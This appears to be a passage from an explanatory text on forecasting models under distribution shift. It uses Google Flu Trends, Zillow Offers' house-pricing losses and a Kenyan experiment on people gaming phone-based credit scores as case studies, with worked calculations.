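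Let Q be the combined share of those 45 searches and P the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. The estimate came from

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The formula has only two fitted numbers, β₀ and β₁, which are the same for every region. On 42 later weeks that the researchers had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

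The requirement was to report the current level of flu before the CDC could, and the specification was to turn Q into P with this formula. The environmental assumption was that a given share of flu searches always goes with the same share of doctor visits. People look up flu remedies when they are ill, but also when the news worries them, so the formula works only while the mix of reasons stays roughly the same. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people, or the recall of a popular cold medicine, could produce a false alarm.

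### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

In spring 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States, and GFT barely registered it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that GFT's estimate of how far flu-like illness rose above its normal level in the first wave was 3% of the official estimate. In New York City, flu-like illness rose to 14.3% of emergency visits, while GFT's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4%.

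Google released a revised model that September, fitted to data that included the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reported that it used about 160 searches instead of about 40. Between the old model and the new one, searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, fell from 48% to 17% of the model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. The revised model followed the autumn wave well, but two years later its estimates were persistently too high.

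| Period | Model in use | CDC | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of spring 2009 wave | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Peak of autumn 2009 wave | Revised | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Week of 1 January 2012 | Revised | 1.74% | 2.86% |
| Week of 13 January 2013 | Revised | 4.52% | 10.56% |

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that GFT's estimate was higher than the CDC's figure in 100 of 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013.

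These errors did not show up in correlation, the usual measure of success, because it measures only whether two series rise and fall together. An estimate that is always double the truth correlates perfectly with it. Olson and colleagues found that GFT's estimates still explained 90% of the variation in the official figures in the 2012–13 season, although they made the epidemic look 2.7 times as large as it was.

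Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that Google would update the model every year. *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the failure, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, acknowledged that the company had not done this because the 2009 model had performed well in the following years. Google released new versions in 2013 and 2014. The 2013 version's estimates were still too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks, and it overestimated the winter peak by about 30%.

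### Did the model learn winter instead of flu?

One explanation is overfitting, in which a model picks up accidental patterns in its training data. Google tested 50 million searches against only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). If each irrelevant search had a one-in-a-million chance of closely following the CDC's figures, about 50 would do so. Many things besides flu peak in winter. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best-matching searches, and the fit became much worse when the researchers added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

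The CDC provided no figures for weeks outside the flu season, so Ginsberg and colleagues had fitted the model without any summer weeks when H1N1 arrived in spring. Cook and colleagues replied that the original model had done equally well on a season held back from the fitting, which suggested it was not overfitted. But the held-back season was another ordinary winter, so that test could not have shown how well the model would work outside the flu season.

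Dependence on winter patterns therefore explains much of the failure in spring 2009. Search behaviour also changed, with people looking up pneumonia and bronchitis less often than expected from the amount of illness. Dependence on winter patterns does not explain the later errors, because the revised model had a summer epidemic in its training data and its worst estimates came in midwinter. Overfitting makes a model unreliable, but it does not by itself explain why the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks.

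### Was it media alarm?

Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13, which they argued led worried but healthy people to search for it. GFT had "spike detectors" that removed sudden bursts of searching, but Google had designed them for bursts of three to seven days, and this one lasted all season. News coverage had had a similar effect in 2008, when traffic on one of the model's searches rose immediately after the *New York Times* printed it.

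Lazer and colleagues doubted that the coverage Google blamed was the main cause, because GFT was already 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year earlier. They also pointed out that the 2009 model had performed relatively well during the alarms over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second objection is less convincing, because Google had fitted that model to data from the bird flu scare and the first months of the swine flu pandemic, which would have favoured searches that those alarms did not affect.

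By a rough calculation, media alarm could account for up to about three of the six percentage points of error. Something else was already wrong before the alarm, since GFT's reading in the first week of 2012 was 1.64 times the official figure. Had the same factor applied a year later, GFT would have reported 7.4%, rather than 10.56%, when the official figure was 4.52%.

### Did Google change the instrument?

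Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever and cough now returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up how flu differs from a cold. Searches for flu treatments and for the differences between flu and a cold rose and fell with GFT's errors.

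Suppose 1,000 ill people each make one flu search in a week. After the redesign, 500 of them also click on a suggested search that the model counts. Q rises by half even though no more people are ill, and if β₁ is close to 1, the model's estimate rises from 4% to nearly 6%.

A change in the measuring instrument caused this drift. The same search volume now corresponds to fewer doctor visits, so P(Y|X), as defined in the first section, has changed. GFT went wrong in seasons of ordinary flu, whereas hospitals in 2020 faced a new disease.

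The evidence is circumstantial, though. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first of these changes, but Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so nearly any error would have followed soon after one. The change of February 2012 came too late to explain the error in January. Frightened people would also look up treatments and ways to tell flu from a cold, so the pattern of errors is also consistent with media alarm. Google never published the list of searches, so outsiders could not determine whether the changes caused the errors. Google could have found out by keeping the old search page for a random share of users and comparing their flu searches with everyone else's.

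### Blue teams and red teams

Lazer's group borrowed terms from military exercises for the two ways people can alter such data. A service's own engineers make "blue team" changes in the course of their work. "Red team" changes come from people who want the data to show something in particular, such as a political campaign that uses tricks to make its candidate trend on Twitter. For GFT, the group had circumstantial evidence of blue team changes, as just described, but saw no sign that anyone was manipulating the flu estimates.

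Red team changes are manipulation, whereas blue team changes are a form of drift for the flu model, because its estimates did not cause them and the engineers who made them were trying to improve search. The two call for different defences. Copeland and colleagues wanted to keep the list of searches confidential because publishing it would skew the model. Secrecy helps against a red team, but it does not protect the model when Google's own engineers redesign the search page, and in this case it also kept outside researchers from finding the fault.

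### Correcting this week's estimate with last month's figures

GFT's errors persisted from week to week, so a recent error was a good guide to the current one. Lazer and colleagues proposed using the CDC's accurate but delayed figures to correct the bias in GFT's prompt estimates. Copeland and colleagues published both sets of figures for the worst weeks, which is enough data to try a simple version of this correction. The example here is set in the week of 20 January 2013 and assumes that the official figures are two weeks behind.

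| Week beginning | CDC | GFT | GFT divided by CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 1.30 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 1.85 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 2.33 |
| 20 January 2013 | not yet known | 9.41% | |

Over the three known weeks, GFT's readings were 1.77 times the official ones. Dividing GFT's 9.41% by 1.77 gives 5.3%. The CDC's figure for the week turned out to be 4.22%, so the correction reduces the error from 5.2 percentage points to 1.1. Using only the latest ratio, 2.33, gives 4.0% and an error of 0.2 points. The latest ratio works better here because GFT's overestimate was growing, but a single week can be unusual.

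The full method lets a regression decide how much weight each figure deserves. With F for the official figure, G for GFT's and t for the current week, Lazer and colleagues fitted

F_t = a + b·G_t + c·F_(t−2) + d·(G_(t−2) − F_(t−2)) + e·(G_(t−3) − F_(t−3)) + s_t

The terms with d and e contain GFT's errors two and three weeks ago, and s_t adjusts for the time of year. In the comparison up to 2013, the average error was 0.486 percentage points for GFT, 0.311 for a model with only old CDC data and the season, and 0.232 for the combination. In the 2013–14 season, these errors were 0.211, 0.233 and 0.085. Thirty weeks of national data were too few for the combination's improvement that season to be statistically significant, but it was clearly significant across the regions.

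Even three-week-old official data predicted the current level of flu better than GFT did. In the example, the figure from three weeks earlier was 4.65%, only 0.4 points off. Flu usually changes little in three weeks, and an old figure is too low when flu is rising and too high when it is falling. GFT was nearly always too high. Its reading for 20 January was 2.2 times the official figure, and the old figure would have been as far off only if flu had fallen by more than half in those three weeks.

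Searches are most valuable when flu is rising fast, which is also when a health department most needs a current number. Suppose the official figure was 2% two weeks ago, when GFT showed 3%, and GFT now shows 6%. GFT's earlier reading was 1.5 times the official figure, so dividing 6% by 1.5 gives a corrected estimate of 4%, compared with the 2% the department would assume from the old figure alone.

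### Was the bad reputation deserved?

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argued that critics had been too harsh. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so the fair comparison is between GFT's estimates and the incomplete figures that officials had at the time. Measured against the final figures, GFT's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first release, excluding 2012–13, when it was 33 times as large. These errors hardly justify using GFT on its own, although its estimates came out about six days before the CDC's first release.

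Their stronger evidence comes from a model they fitted to GFT's current estimate and both sources' figures from the previous three weeks. The corrected estimates had 44% less squared error than GFT's overall and 80% less in 2012–13, and they were more accurate than the CDC's own first release. So the searches still contained useful information about flu in the years when the published estimates were far off.

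Correcting a model's output in this way is called recalibration. Refitting goes further and changes which inputs the model uses and how much each one counts. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) treats the choice between the two as a decision problem. It uses GFT as a case and finds that declining accuracy over time played a major role in GFT's errors in 2011–12. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a system that does both. It combines searches with past CDC reports and the season, selects the useful searches automatically, and trains only on the preceding two years, so the effects of an old search page eventually drop out of its data.

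### A forecast from one number

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested an even simpler alternative, which predicts that this week's percentage will equal last week's. Between March 2007 and August 2015, this rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for GFT. With the CDC's first-release figures instead of the final ones, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. GFT still did much better than always predicting zero, which had an error of 1.94.

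The rule's drawback is that its prediction for the current week is ready only one day before that week ends, because the CDC publishes the previous week's figure on Friday. GFT updated its estimate daily, while anyone using the rule on a Tuesday would have had to rely on an official figure that was a week older.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute the result partly to simplicity, since a rule with no fitted numbers cannot overfit. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that adaptability matters more. When the average level of a series jumps, a model fitted to the old level keeps making the same error until someone updates it, while the last-value rule is wrong once and then starts from the new level. Designers can build a complex model that adapts too. Castle also notes that the rule fails during exponential growth. If cases double every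 week, its prediction is always half the true number.

In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried adding part or all of the latest week's change to the forecast. This improved average accuracy only slightly over those eight years, but most of those weeks were calm, so the result is weak evidence about the first weeks of a pandemic. Castle's explanation fits the GFT record better, because the corrected models in the previous section were more complex than GFT and also more accurate.

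### How forecasters score flu predictions now

In recent seasons, American flu forecasting has focused on hospital admissions instead of doctor visits. Each week, research teams in the CDC's FluSight exercise predict how many people with confirmed flu will be admitted to hospital over the next few weeks. Some teams model how infection spreads, others use machine learning, and search data are at most one input among several. The CDC combines the entries into a joint forecast and compares each entry with a baseline that repeats the latest figure, much like the rule that beat GFT.

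Teams submit ranges as well as single numbers, and the score rewards ranges that are narrow but still contain the outcome. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

and lower is better. Suppose a team gives an 80% range of 4,000 to 6,000 admissions, so α is 0.2, and the outcome is 7,000. The score is 2,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 12,000. A more cautious range of 3,000 to 8,000 would have scored 5,000. FluSight uses a weighted average of such scores over ranges of different widths, together with the error of the central estimate. Unlike correlation, this score would have penalised GFT heavily for being confidently twice too high.

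Both scoring and recalibration depend on getting the true figure soon. Flu surveillance supplies it within weeks, but a company that buys houses may wait months to learn what they sell for.

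## Zillow Offers: pricing houses in a changing market against informed sellers

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and has published automated home valuations, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it also began to buy houses through a programme called Zillow Offers. An owner could ask for a cash offer, and if she accepted, Zillow bought the house, made light repairs and put it back on the market. Firms that do this are called iBuyers.

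Zillow's margins were thin. Zillow Group's *Exhibit 99.2*, a supplement to its results, gives averages for the 3,032 homes it sold in the third quarter of 2021. Zillow paid $354,482 for each home, spent $25,209 on repairs, holding costs, selling costs and interest, and resold it for $386,772. That left $7,081, or 1.8% of the sale price, so a forecast 2% too high would have wiped out the profit.

Zillow's requirement was to buy houses at prices it could recover on resale. The specification was to forecast the resale price and base the offer on it. Chief executive Rich Barton said the business needed accurate forecasts three to six months ahead (quoted in Fortune, 2021). This approach relied on three assumptions about the environment: that prices over the next few months would follow the recent trend, that forecast errors would average out over many houses, and that Zillow's own purchases would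 not move local prices.

### The announcement of November 2021

On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter.

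Reports of the workforce's size ranged from over 6,400 (Michigan Public, 2021) to roughly 8,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) later put the job losses at 2,000.

The final losses on unsold homes were smaller than Zillow had expected. Zillow Group's annual report, *Form 10-K*, lists write-downs of $408 million for all of 2021, only about $104 million more than in the third quarter alone. The segment still lost $881 million that year, after losing $320 million in 2020.

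### A slowdown is enough

House prices were still rising when Zillow made these losses. *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* (Lambert, 2021) reports that they had risen by a record 19.9% over a year, and that two weeks after announcing the closure, Zillow forecast a further rise of 13.6% by October 2022.

A buyer who counts on fast price growth can lose money even while prices are still rising. Suppose Zillow sets its offers to break even if prices keep rising at 19.9% a year, but growth slows to 13.6%. After three months, a house bought for $400,000 would be worth $5,600 less than Zillow expected, or 1.4% of the purchase price. After six months, the shortfall would be $11,700, or 2.9%.

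Zillow had aimed to keep its result per home within two percentage points of breaking even. On the earnings call the day of the announcement (Zillow Group, 2021), Barton said the result had instead swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. A slowdown of the size given above would explain between a fifth and three-fifths of that loss. Growth may have slowed far more in the places where Zillow bought. If it had stopped altogether, the shortfall would have been 4.6% to 9.5%, which could account for the whole loss.

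The gain in the second quarter also came from a forecasting error. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, said on the call that the models had not kept up with rising prices in the first half of the year, and that growth then slowed sharply. In such a market, recalibrating on recent errors, which improved the flu estimates, can make forecasts worse, because a model that was too low in spring is corrected upward just as growth slows.

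### Errors that volume does not cancel

A company that buys thousands of houses might expect its pricing errors to cancel out. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of $20,000, the average error over the 9,790 homes Zillow owned at the end of September 2021 would typically be about $200 ($20,000 divided by the square root of 9,790).

However, an error in the forecast trend affects every house at once. If the model forecasts prices 5% higher than they turn out to be, the average error stays at 5% whether Zillow owns ten houses or ten thousand, while the total loss grows with the number of houses. Barton told investors that the business would have had to be ten or twenty times larger to be consistently profitable. At ten times the size, a proportional write-down would have been about $3 billion, nearly as much as the $3.2 billion the company held in cash and investments.

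### Finding out after buying thousands more

Zillow learned whether it had paid the right price for a house only when it resold the house. Machine-learning engineers call this a problem of **delayed labels**, meaning that the true outcomes become known only long after the prediction. Zillow had owned the homes it sold in the third quarter for 74 days on average. It bought 9,680 homes that quarter, and at that rate it would have bought about 7,800 homes in 74 days at prices that might contain the same error.

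Early sales can also be misleading, because desirable houses sell quickly and overpriced ones stay on the market. In the third quarter, Zillow made $7,081 per home sold, but wrote down the homes it still owned by an average of $31,000. The drop in profit from about $18,700 per home in the first half of the year was a warning, but a manager who checked only whether completed sales were profitable would have kept buying.

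Pausing new offers doesn't stop the losses at once either. When Zillow paused them in October, it had already signed contracts to buy many more homes, and it expected most of its fourth-quarter losses to come from these.

Zillow could detect errors in its estimate of the price trend before reselling its own houses, because prices from other sales show within weeks whether a market is slowing. But those prices cannot show whether the houses Zillow bought were worse than its model assumed.

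### Sellers who know more than the forecast

An owner knows things about her house that no database contains, such as damp in the basement or a noisy neighbour. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values one at $420,000 and the other at $380,000, so its average error is zero. If Zillow offers these amounts to owners who know the true value, the first will accept and the second will refuse, so Zillow buys one house and overpays by $20,000.

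This is **adverse selection**: the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom it is too generous. To work out the average loss, let V be the true value of a house and let the forecast be F = V + e, where the error e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Zillow offers F, and the owner accepts only if F is greater than V, which means only if e is positive. The average overpayment on accepted offers is therefore the average of the positive errors:

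E[e | e > 0] = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

If σ is 5% of a $400,000 house, or $20,000, Zillow overpays by about $16,000 per purchase, even though its forecasts are correct on average. Unlike people who alter their own data to suit a scoring rule, sellers can cause this loss just by choosing when to accept an offer.

The model in the example has no bias, so removing bias cannot fix this. Making individual forecasts more precise reduces the loss proportionally. Halving σ to 2.5% halves the loss to $8,000, still more than Zillow's actual profit per home.

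Testing the model on past sales, as is usual, would also miss the problem. Barton said that Zillow had checked its plan against historical data and in many simulations. But past sales include every kind of house, while Zillow would own only those whose owners accepted its offers. A forecast with no average error across all past sales can still be $16,000 too high, on average, for the houses Zillow buys.

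Zillow's published accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much it could overpay. According to its annual report, half of all Zestimates were within 2.65% of the sale price for homes already listed for sale, and within 7.26% for other homes. If the errors are normally distributed, the average overpayment is about 1.18 times this median error. On a $400,000 house, that is about $12,500 for listed homes and $34,000 for unlisted ones. Zillow could do better than the second figure because its pricing analysts also reviewed offers. But a Zestimate is an estimate of today's price, and predicting the price several months ahead is harder.

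### What a lower offer does

If owners accept only offers above the true value, an iBuyer that offers less than its forecast will have smaller and rarer losses but never a profit. It can make money only from people who will accept less than their house is worth in return for a quick and certain sale.

The table shows the results with σ at $20,000, before repairs and other costs. In the middle columns owners insist on the full value, while in the last two they would accept $20,000 less for convenience.

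| Offer | Full value: share who accept | Average result per purchase | Convenience: share who accept | Average result per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | 50% | −$16,000 | 84% | −$5,800 |
| $20,000 less | 16% | −$10,500 | 50% | +$4,000 |
| $40,000 less | 2% | −$7,500 | 16% | +$9,500 |

Even when owners are willing to give up $20,000, a $20,000 discount earns only $4,000 per house, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Doubling the discount more than doubles the profit per house but cuts purchases by two-thirds. Neither discount would earn enough to cover the roughly $18,000 Zillow spent on selling, holding and financing each home. The business therefore needs either more precise forecasts or owners who will pay more for convenience.

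Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. If the forecast error alone had decided who accepted, these would have been the tenth of owners whose homes the model overvalued most, with an average error of 1.75σ, or $35,000. Some owners accepted because they needed to move quickly, so the actual average error was probably lower.

### Evidence from other house buyers

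*Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) studied iBuyers' purchases and sales. A simple formula based on recorded features explained their prices well, which is consistent with algorithmic pricing. The firms earned a 5% spread between buying and selling prices, and they chose markets where houses sell easily and automatic valuations are accurate. The researchers interpret this choice of markets as a response to adverse selection, since a fast offer leaves no time to learn what the algorithm cannot capture. The first version was published in December 2020, almost a year before Zillow closed its programme, and used data from 2013–2018, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

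They then built a model of the market and fitted it to these data. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four researchers, writes in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract so many problem houses that iBuyers' market share collapses. That threshold depends on the model's assumptions about how sellers behave, but it suggests that rapid growth is dangerous, because a firm that starts with the houses that are easiest to value has to move on to harder ones as it expands. Zillow sold 583 homes in the third quarter of 2020 and bought 9,680 in the same quarter a year later.

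### Did Zillow move the prices it was predicting?

Americans buy about 6.1 million existing homes a year, so Zillow's purchases that quarter were roughly 0.6% of the national total, too few to affect national prices. But Zillow bought in only a few dozen markets, and could have had a much larger share in some neighbourhoods. If it pays $420,000 for a $400,000 house there, the recorded price becomes evidence of what the houses next door are worth, and the next offers go up. The effect reverses when the company sells. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* cited a report that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to large investors, which would have kept those homes from all competing for the same local buyers.

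Zillow could also influence prices without buying any houses. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) used updates to the Zestimate algorithm to measure how much asking and sale prices respond to the published Zestimate. It found that buyers and sellers rely on the number, and that later versions of the algorithm are trained on the resulting sales. Suppose a house worth $400,000 has a Zestimate of $420,000 and sells for $410,000. Compared with the sale price, the estimate appears to be off by $10,000, but the true error is $20,000. This feedback loop makes the model look more accurate than it is. The study does not measure the effect of Zillow's own purchases.

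### Four explanations for the losses

When Zillow stopped making new offers in October, it blamed a shortage of workers and supplies for renovating homes. The shortage was one reason third-quarter revenue fell short of its target, but it explains little of the write-down. Holding costs and interest came to about $61 a day per home, so a two-month delay would have cost about $3,700 per home, compared with an average write-down of $31,000. Zillow had also owned the unsold homes for only 44 days on average.

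The shortage did not force Zillow to close Offers either. Barton said that the company could have solved its operational problems, and its forecasting problems in most markets, but that growing to the necessary size would have put too much capital at risk for the likely return. Zillow also had little reason to persist, since its advertising business was profitable without Offers.

Barton was asked on the call whether the losses came from the forecasts or from a swing in actual prices, and he blamed the forecasts. The two explanations overlap, because the forecasts went wrong when the market changed pace.

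Shareholders who sued Zillow allege instead that managers overrode the algorithm. According to the summary of their claims in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), they allege that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021 and launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up, and that purchasing managers then added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's offers. On a $400,000 house, 7% is $28,000, so overlays near the maximum could explain most of the losses without any fault in the model.

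These are allegations, and the court was deciding only whether the shareholders could sue as a group. An appeals court upheld its decision in 2025. Zillow Group's *Zillow v. Jaeger Cert Reply Brief* (2026) shows that the company was still asking the Supreme Court to review the case in August 2026. Parker's account supports part of the allegations, since he said the company had decided to buy homes faster, but he did not say how much this added to its offers.

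The public evidence therefore suggests that the labour shortage was probably not the main cause of the losses, but it does not show how much the trend forecast, the overlays and adverse selection each contributed. Zillow's filings give only totals and averages. Separating the causes would require a record of each offer, including the model's forecast, any change an analyst or manager made, and the seller's answer.

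With such a record, Zillow's original forecasts could be compared with what other buyers later paid for many of the houses whose owners had refused its offers. If the forecasts were too high for these houses as well, the trend was wrong. If they were about right or slightly low for these houses, but too high for the ones Zillow bought, adverse selection was the likelier cause. An overlay would appear as the difference between the forecast and the offer.

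## A field experiment in Kenya: people who change their phone use to suit a scoring rule

Zillow's sellers only had to decide whether to accept an offer, but people who borrow through a phone app can also change the data that the lender sees.

Banks usually judge applicants by their credit history, which many people in developing countries don't have. Digital lenders instead ask applicants to install an app that records how they use their phones. A model trained on earlier borrowers turns these records into a credit score, because phone habits help predict who repays. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding.

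The requirement is to lend to people who will repay, and the specification is to give high scores to phone records that resemble those of good borrowers. The environmental assumption is that people still use their phones as they did when nobody scored them on it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, predicts that this assumption will fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

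### 1,557 phones in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how much damage people do when they change their behaviour to suit a scoring rule, and whether a designer can plan for it. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, battery level and location.

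Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people directly. Participants received a small fixed sum each week for uploading their data, plus any earnings from that week's "challenge". The maximum was 250 Kenyan shillings at first and later 1,000 (about $10). Average payouts were similar to a typical digital loan at the time, about $4.80.

In control weeks, participants could use their phones as they liked, which showed the researchers their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. These payments showed how easily people could change each habit.

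The final phase imitated a credit score. The app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings ($10) if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. It had eight such targets, including income, marital status and the score on an intelligence test. The researchers knew the answers from a survey and from control weeks, so they could calculate what each person should have received. For income, someone at or above the 90th percentile should have received the full amount and everyone else proportionally less.

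Participants were randomly assigned to a secret or a public rule. With a secret rule, they learned only the target and the maximum reward. With a public rule, they also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders that showed what different numbers of calls and texts would earn. Each rule used at most three behaviours so that it would fit on a small screen.

### What it costs to change a habit

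Let x be the number of texts someone naturally sends in a week, β the payment per text, and c a measure of how hard it is to change the number. The model assumes that the person sends the number z that maximises

βz − ½c(z − x)²

This is the manipulator's problem from the first section with a particular cost function, in which each further change costs more than the last. The solution is

z = x + β/c

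In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a revised version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) estimated c at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, with payments in US cents. Paying one cent per text should therefore produce about 29 more texts a week, while paying one cent per call should produce only two more calls. Incoming texts and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much someone's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

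If everyone sent 29 more texts, the designer could subtract the same amount from every payment and lose no accuracy. The rule loses accuracy because people differ in how easily they can change their habits, so someone who can do so easily ends up with a higher payment than someone with the same income who can't.

The standard model was LASSO, a form of linear regression that keeps only the most useful inputs. It chooses the weights that best fit natural behaviour. The alternative, which Björkegren and colleagues call strategy-robust, chooses α and β to minimise the average of

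(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

where y is the payment a person deserves and α is a constant. The weight β now appears twice, because it determines both how much each text counts and how many texts people send. The method also allows for c to differ between people.

For income, the standard rule started at 301 shillings, added 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust rule paid almost as much for calls but subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change. Gaming changes a payment by β²/c, so cutting β, the weight on texts sent, by 73%, as the robust rule does, cuts that distortion by 93%.

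A cruder approach is to drop every behaviour that is easy to change. In the researchers' simulations, this removed useful information and, in extreme cases, left the model with nothing to predict from.

### What happened when the rule was public

People who saw the rule tended to follow it. Across all the targets, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rule was public, against 39% when it was secret and participants had to guess what a high earner's phone use looks like.

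The table gives the typical difference between what the app paid and what people deserved (the root mean squared error), averaged over all targets.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast for a public rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, public rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The 2020 version put this increase at about 8%. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

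The result for income alone was much less clear. The robust rule's error was 5% smaller, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The incentive was also tiny, since sending ten fewer texts earned a participant about four cents.

The forecasts ranked the two rules correctly but greatly overestimated the harm from gaming. The model predicted that the standard rule's error would rise by more than $4 when the rule became public, but it rose by 86 cents. Most people evidently gamed the rule less than the model assumed.

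There are two more reasons not to generalise from the 11%. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose the targets partly because the two rules differed, which favours targets that are sensitive to gaming. Phone use was also a poor guide to some of these targets, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence scores. For intelligence, people above the median deserved $10 and the rest nothing, so paying everyone $5 would have given an error of about $5.00, barely worse than the $4.97 expected from the standard rule without any gaming.

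A lender is unlikely to spend months paying customers to send texts just to measure c. The 2026 appendix reports a cheaper method. The researchers asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. In simulations, a rule built on these predictions achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

### Why retraining may not catch up

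Companies usually respond by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the costs they had measured. Accuracy came close to the robust rule's after about four rounds and then declined. For predictions of intelligence, it eventually fell below the accuracy of the original rule.

In another simulation, which used invented figures for how hard each behaviour was to change, repeated retraining never produced a stable model. The first model relied on the most informative behaviour, which was also the easiest to change, so people changed it. That behaviour then no longer predicted anything, so the second model gave it no weight. People then had no reason to fake it, so it became informative again, and the third model used it again. After 1,000 rounds the weights were still alternating. Each model fitted its training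 data well but failed once people responded to it.

Designers build each new model on the assumption that people will keep behaving as they did under the previous one. They can avoid the cycle if they work out how people will respond to a rule before choosing it.

### The game of Jury and Contestant

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) had already described this idea as a game between two players. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. The Contestant knows the rule and faces the manipulator's problem from the first section, so she changes her true features x to whatever features z leave her best off after the cost of the change. The Jury sees only z but wants its decisions to be right about x. In the notation of the first section, it must choose θ knowing that the data will come from D(θ).

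Suppose that applicants with a true score of 60 or more deserve a loan, and the lender sets the pass mark at 60. Passing is worth $20 to an applicant and each extra point costs $2, so nobody will gain more than ten points. Applicants with a true score of 50 or more can therefore pass, though one at exactly 50 only breaks even.

If the lender raises the mark to 70, it can again accept exactly the people who deserve a loan, although it never sees their true scores. An applicant whose true score is 60 can still reach the mark, but one at 59 would have to spend $22 to gain $20.

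The calculation is easy because there is one score and one price per point. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible accuracy for a class of "separable" cost functions. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is hard in general. A lender with a thousand phone features will therefore usually have to accept an approximation, such as the linear rules used in Kenya.

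### The honest applicants' bill

The higher mark makes the selection accurate, but deserving applicants must spend money to reach it. Suppose there is one applicant at each whole score. With the mark at 60, the ten applicants from 50 to 59 spend a total of $110 to get loans they don't deserve. With the mark at 70, those ten give up, but the ten from 60 to 69 must spend the same total to get loans they deserved all along, and the lender receives none of the money in either case.

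The higher mark also works only if every applicant games the rule. Some won't know how, and others will think it dishonest. If half don't game it, a mark of 60 lets in about five undeserving people and a mark of 70 shuts out about five deserving ones. This is a real risk, because a lender who had trusted the Kenyan forecasts would have prepared for far more gaming than occurred.

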